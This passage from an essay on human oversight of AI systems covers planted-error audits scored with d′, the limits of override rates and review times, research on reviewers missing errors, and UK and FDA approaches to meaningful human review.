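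All four conditions also apply to the stages of building a system, although both groups were thinking mainly of running systems, and Sterz and colleagues expressly exclude engineering decisions from oversight.

| Condition | Supervising the running model | Reviewing labels | Reviewing a test or release file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Move a message or stop the model | Change a label or reject a batch | Order a new test or refuse the launch |
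| Epistemic access | The message and the score, in time to act | The message and the current guide | The missed messages, earlier failed attempts and staff objections |
| Self-control | Staying alert through a quiet shift | Staying alert through hundreds of similar messages | Enough hours to read the file before the launch date |
| Fitting intentions | Willing to stop the model although it makes more work | Not paid by the number of labels approved | Nothing to gain from a pass |

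Reviewers at the building stages have more time to think, because no patient is waiting. A less obvious disadvantage is that they may get little feedback on their decisions. A nurse on shift may hear by evening that a patient got worse, but a doctor reviewing labels may never learn which of her rulings were wrong, so she has little chance to improve.

The four conditions are more useful for explaining why oversight failed than for proving that it works. According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer has enough knowledge when she knows enough to achieve her objectives. Her job description or training certificate can't show this, so somebody has to measure it.

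### Planting errors

The most direct test is to put known errors into a reviewer's work and count how many she finds. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person has to pick out signs of trouble from a mass of ordinary information. The theory behind this provides three measures. The hit rate is the share of errors that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that she flags. The index *d*′ ("d-prime") combines the two to show how well she distinguishes errors from sound items:

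*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(5%) is about −1.645. A *d*′ of 0 means the reviewer does no better than chance.

Suppose the hospital gives a doctor 200 labelled messages and an auditor has planted wrong labels on 40 of them. The doctor flags 10 of the 40 wrong labels and 8 of the 160 sound ones. Her hit rate is 25% and her false-alarm rate is 5%, so

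*d*′ = −0.674 − (−1.645) ≈ 0.97

The log would list all 200 messages as reviewed, even though she missed 30 of the 40 errors. Three other invented reviewers, B to D, show why the hospital needs both rates.

| Reviewer | Errors flagged, of 40 | Sound items flagged, of 160 | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the doctor) | 10 | 8 | 25% | 5% | 0.97 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
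| C | 30 | 60 | 75% | 37.5% | 0.99 |
| D | 36 | 8 | 90% | 5% | 2.93 |

B finds as many errors as the doctor but does no better than someone flagging messages at random. C finds three times as many because she flags far more messages, both with and without errors, but her *d*′ is almost the same as the doctor's. The doctor could get results like C's by being more willing to object, but she would need better information, more skill or more time to get results like D's.

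The index assumes that the evidence for an error follows two normal curves of equal width, which is only roughly true of real reviewers. The formula also gives no finite value when a rate is 0% or 100%, so analysts usually add half an item to the count and one to the total in those cases. The estimate is also imprecise with only forty errors. The 95% confidence interval for the doctor's *d*′ runs from about 0.4 to 1.5, which is narrow enough to show that she is not guessing and is well below D.

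To find out why she missed 30 errors, the auditor can show her the same messages a week later, mixed with some correct ones, and give her as long as she likes. If she finds 25 of the errors, she probably lacked time or attention the first time. If she still misses 25, she may need training or may be missing information, such as the latest version of the guide.

The audit's error rate of one message in five is far higher than most reviewers meet in ordinary work, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The hospital would get a more realistic figure by spreading its 40 errors over several weeks of normal work. Reviewers should know that audits happen but not when. A planted error in a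 live queue could hurt someone, so the auditor should use copies of messages that nurses have already answered.

The auditor can also only plant errors she has thought of. If she works only from the labelling guide, the audit will miss the guide's gaps, so some planted items should come from complaints and incidents.

Release decisions are too rare to yield meaningful rates. The medical director may see two files a year, which is too few to calculate a useful *d*′. The hospital could instead spend an afternoon rehearsing the decision with an old file in which the auditor has planted a flaw, such as removing the staffing rota or including training messages in the test set. If the director signs the file, the hospital learns that the director's review can miss such a flaw.

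### What override rates and review times can show

Most organisations don't plant errors. They count how often reviewers overrule the system and how long they take, since software records both automatically.

An override rate depends on both the quality of the system and the quality of the reviewer. The doctor in the audit flagged 18 of 200 items, or 9%, which looks attentive. But a reviewer would have the same rate whether all 18 flags were correct, which would catch 45% of the errors, or the flags were random, which would catch about 9%.

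The rate is more informative when the hospital has a separate estimate of how often the system is wrong. If an independent sample shows that 4% of labels are wrong, a reviewer who has approved 1,000 labels without changing any has probably missed about 40 errors.

Review times can sometimes show that a reviewer isn't exercising judgement. At 250 words a minute, a 150-word message takes 36 seconds to read, so a reviewer who approves a string of them after four seconds each is not reading them. But a long review time proves little, because the reviewer may have left the message open while answering the phone. A change in one person's times is often the best clue. If a reviewer's median falls from 40 seconds to 9 over a month while the messages stay the same length, somebody should ask why. She may have become more skilled, or a manager may have given her twice as many messages. Gaube and colleagues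 warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly.

Once reviewers know that managers track their review times and override rates, they can make both look good by waiting 36 seconds per item and overruling one item in twenty. They would find it harder to catch planted errors without examining the items.

### Evidence that review often fails

Laws and policies rarely require tests like this. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made entirely by machine, and others emphasised that officials must keep their discretion. According to Crick's summary in *Human rights in the loop* (2026), Green argues that the policies often assume people can do things that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably, and so may give false reassurance about flawed systems. Green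 wanted institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

Green criticises policies that assume oversight works, but doesn't show that oversight never works. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators caught a machine's errors, and describe the research as mixed. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. So before the hospital asks a nurse to correct a model, it should find out how well she does the task by herself.

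More recent studies give reasons to worry about skilled reviewers too. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers put deliberate errors into the advice that half of the doctors received on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. All of the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which didn't make them immune to bad advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

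Relying on a system may also weaken the skill needed to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies in four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than the AI may explain the drop. If the effect is real, a hospital can't assume that a reviewer who passed an audit last year would pass it now.

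*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on the reviewer's sense of responsibility when overseeing a drone. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash than participants with a meaningful choice. The findings don't show whether feeling responsible helps reviewers catch errors, but they suggest that an organisation that removes a reviewer's power to refuse may also weaken her sense of connection to the outcome. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), based on workshops and research on job design, suggests that stimulating work with some autonomy could make good intentions more likely, although designers can't stop someone with a conflict of interest from doing the job badly.

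### Whether anyone can review a long, fluent output

Labels are short, and a reviewer can compare each one with the message. Case summaries and risk assessments written by language models are much harder to check. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) uses the example of policing to argue that human review of such documents is often incoherent as a safeguard.

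Relins and Birks accept that people can oversee a narrow tool. A model that scores the chance of reoffending has a known error rate, and the officer can add context that the model lacks without checking its workings. But when a language model condenses a case file into three pages of analysis, it does the officer's own job. They argue that she can meaningfully verify the analysis only if she already knows the right one or works it out herself. In the first case the model's contribution is redundant, and in the second she repeats the work it was supposed to save.

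Good writing makes the problem worse. A well-argued report from a colleague is some evidence that the colleague thought it through, but this inference may be less reliable when a model wrote the report. Relins and Birks cite a study by Hackenburg and colleagues of 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people, in which changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Relins and Birks's argument assumes that checking an analysis takes about as much work as producing it. That depends on the kind of error. Suppose each statement in a summary links to a page in the file. An officer could check twelve statements in perhaps twelve minutes, while reading the whole file would take two hours. She would catch invented facts and misquotations, but she would not notice that the summary leaves out a threat to kill on page 47, because no link leads there. Relins and Birks are therefore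 largely right about omissions. The police could reduce the problem by having someone search every file for a short list of dangers, such as weapons, children in the home and earlier threats, but that would cover only the dangers on the list.

Sampling can estimate how often a model makes serious errors, but it can't find every summary that contains one. If a model writes 1,000 summaries a month and each would take a person 40 minutes, officers could write 60 of them independently in 40 hours instead of spending 667 hours on all of them. If none of the model's versions of those 60 contained a serious error, its true error rate would probably be below 5%. Nearly 50 of the month's summaries could still be seriously wrong, and nobody would know which ones.

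Relins and Birks raise two difficulties that sampling doesn't remove. People may not agree on what counts as a good summary, and a summary written for convenience may later be what a supervisor reads when deding whether a child is safe. An acceptable error rate for the first use may be far too high for the second. A force could label each summary with the uses its sample supports and send officers back to the file for anything else.

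Giving people narrower tasks is the most promising response. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set contains only one answer, the system uses it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, this restriction made the person and system together more accurate. The method suits choices between categories but would not work for a three-page narrative.

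Relins and Birks also prefer narrow tools where they are available, but would treat anything built on a general-purpose model as general-purpose, even if it is packaged for a narrow task. That seems too strict for outputs that people can score. If a language model only copies the date of an offence from a form, a force can compare 500 dates with the originals and calculate an error rate, as it would for any other tool. The force would have to repeat the comparison whenever the supplier changed the model.

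So the argument holds for the most common arrangement, in which a busy person reads each long document and clicks "approve". It is less convincing for arrangements that divide the checking into parts and measure each one. An auditor could test the disagreement by planting invented facts in some summaries, deleting important facts from others, and recording how many of each the reviewers find and how long they take. If reviewers find most of both in a quarter of the time it takes to write a summary, Relins and Birks are wrong about that task. If they find the inventions but miss the deletions, which seems more likely, the force will know which part of the work it can't delegate to the model. Relins and Birks recommend pausing police use of general-purpose models until methods and findings specific to policing exist, and this test would be one way to start producing them.

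### What a UK committee and a US regulator expect

Public bodies have begun to reject token review but have been less clear about how to detect it. In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee says a person reviewing an automated outcome should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer also needs enough time, and permission to act on that view.

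These checks matter in UK law because a person can lose rights when an official takes part in a decision. Since 5 February 2026, people subject to significant decisions made solely by automated processing of personal data have had the right to be given information about the decision, put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that these safeguards don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced them. If an authority passes off a four-second approval as meaningful involvement, the person affected may get neither the safeguards nor a real review.

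Huq looks for a remedy in the 1976 *Tameside* case, in which the House of Lords considered whether a minister had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed for a decision. Huq argues that when AI materially influences an official decision, those steps should include asking whether the system is suitable and reliable. Authorities would still have a lot of room, since courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Huq's argument is about the system, but an official who relies on colleagues to catch its errors arguably also needs to know how often those colleagues succeed.

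The committee's proposals are only recommendations. Privacy International, a campaign group, reports that the government's deadline for responding has passed with no commitments.

In the United States, the FDA has already acted against a company that relied on AI without checking it. The FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter of 2 April to a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan that had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records. Inspectors found that the company had distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process (showing that it reliably makes what it should). The company replied that it hadn't known this was legally required because the AI agent never mentioned it.

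The letter cites the failure to review the AI's documents as a violation in itself. If the company resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear whatever the AI produces. Manufacturing Chemist, a trade magazine, reports that the letter is believed to be the first enforcement action to name misuse of AI as a deficiency in drug manufacturing practice. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026), however, counts it as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI.

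The company had many problems besides AI. Inspectors found insects and filth, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. Its quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release, so it was also failing to have people review ordinary paperwork.

That makes the FDA's remedy look incomplete. The FDA specifies who must clear the documents and gives that person the authority to refuse, which is more than many frameworks do. But the missing validation was an omission, the kind of error a reader is least likely to notice in a fluent document. A reviewer who didn't know the rule could have read every page carefully and still approved the documents. The letter tells the company to hire a qualified consultant if it resumes production. The consultant could test the quality unit by giving it procedures with the validation step removed.
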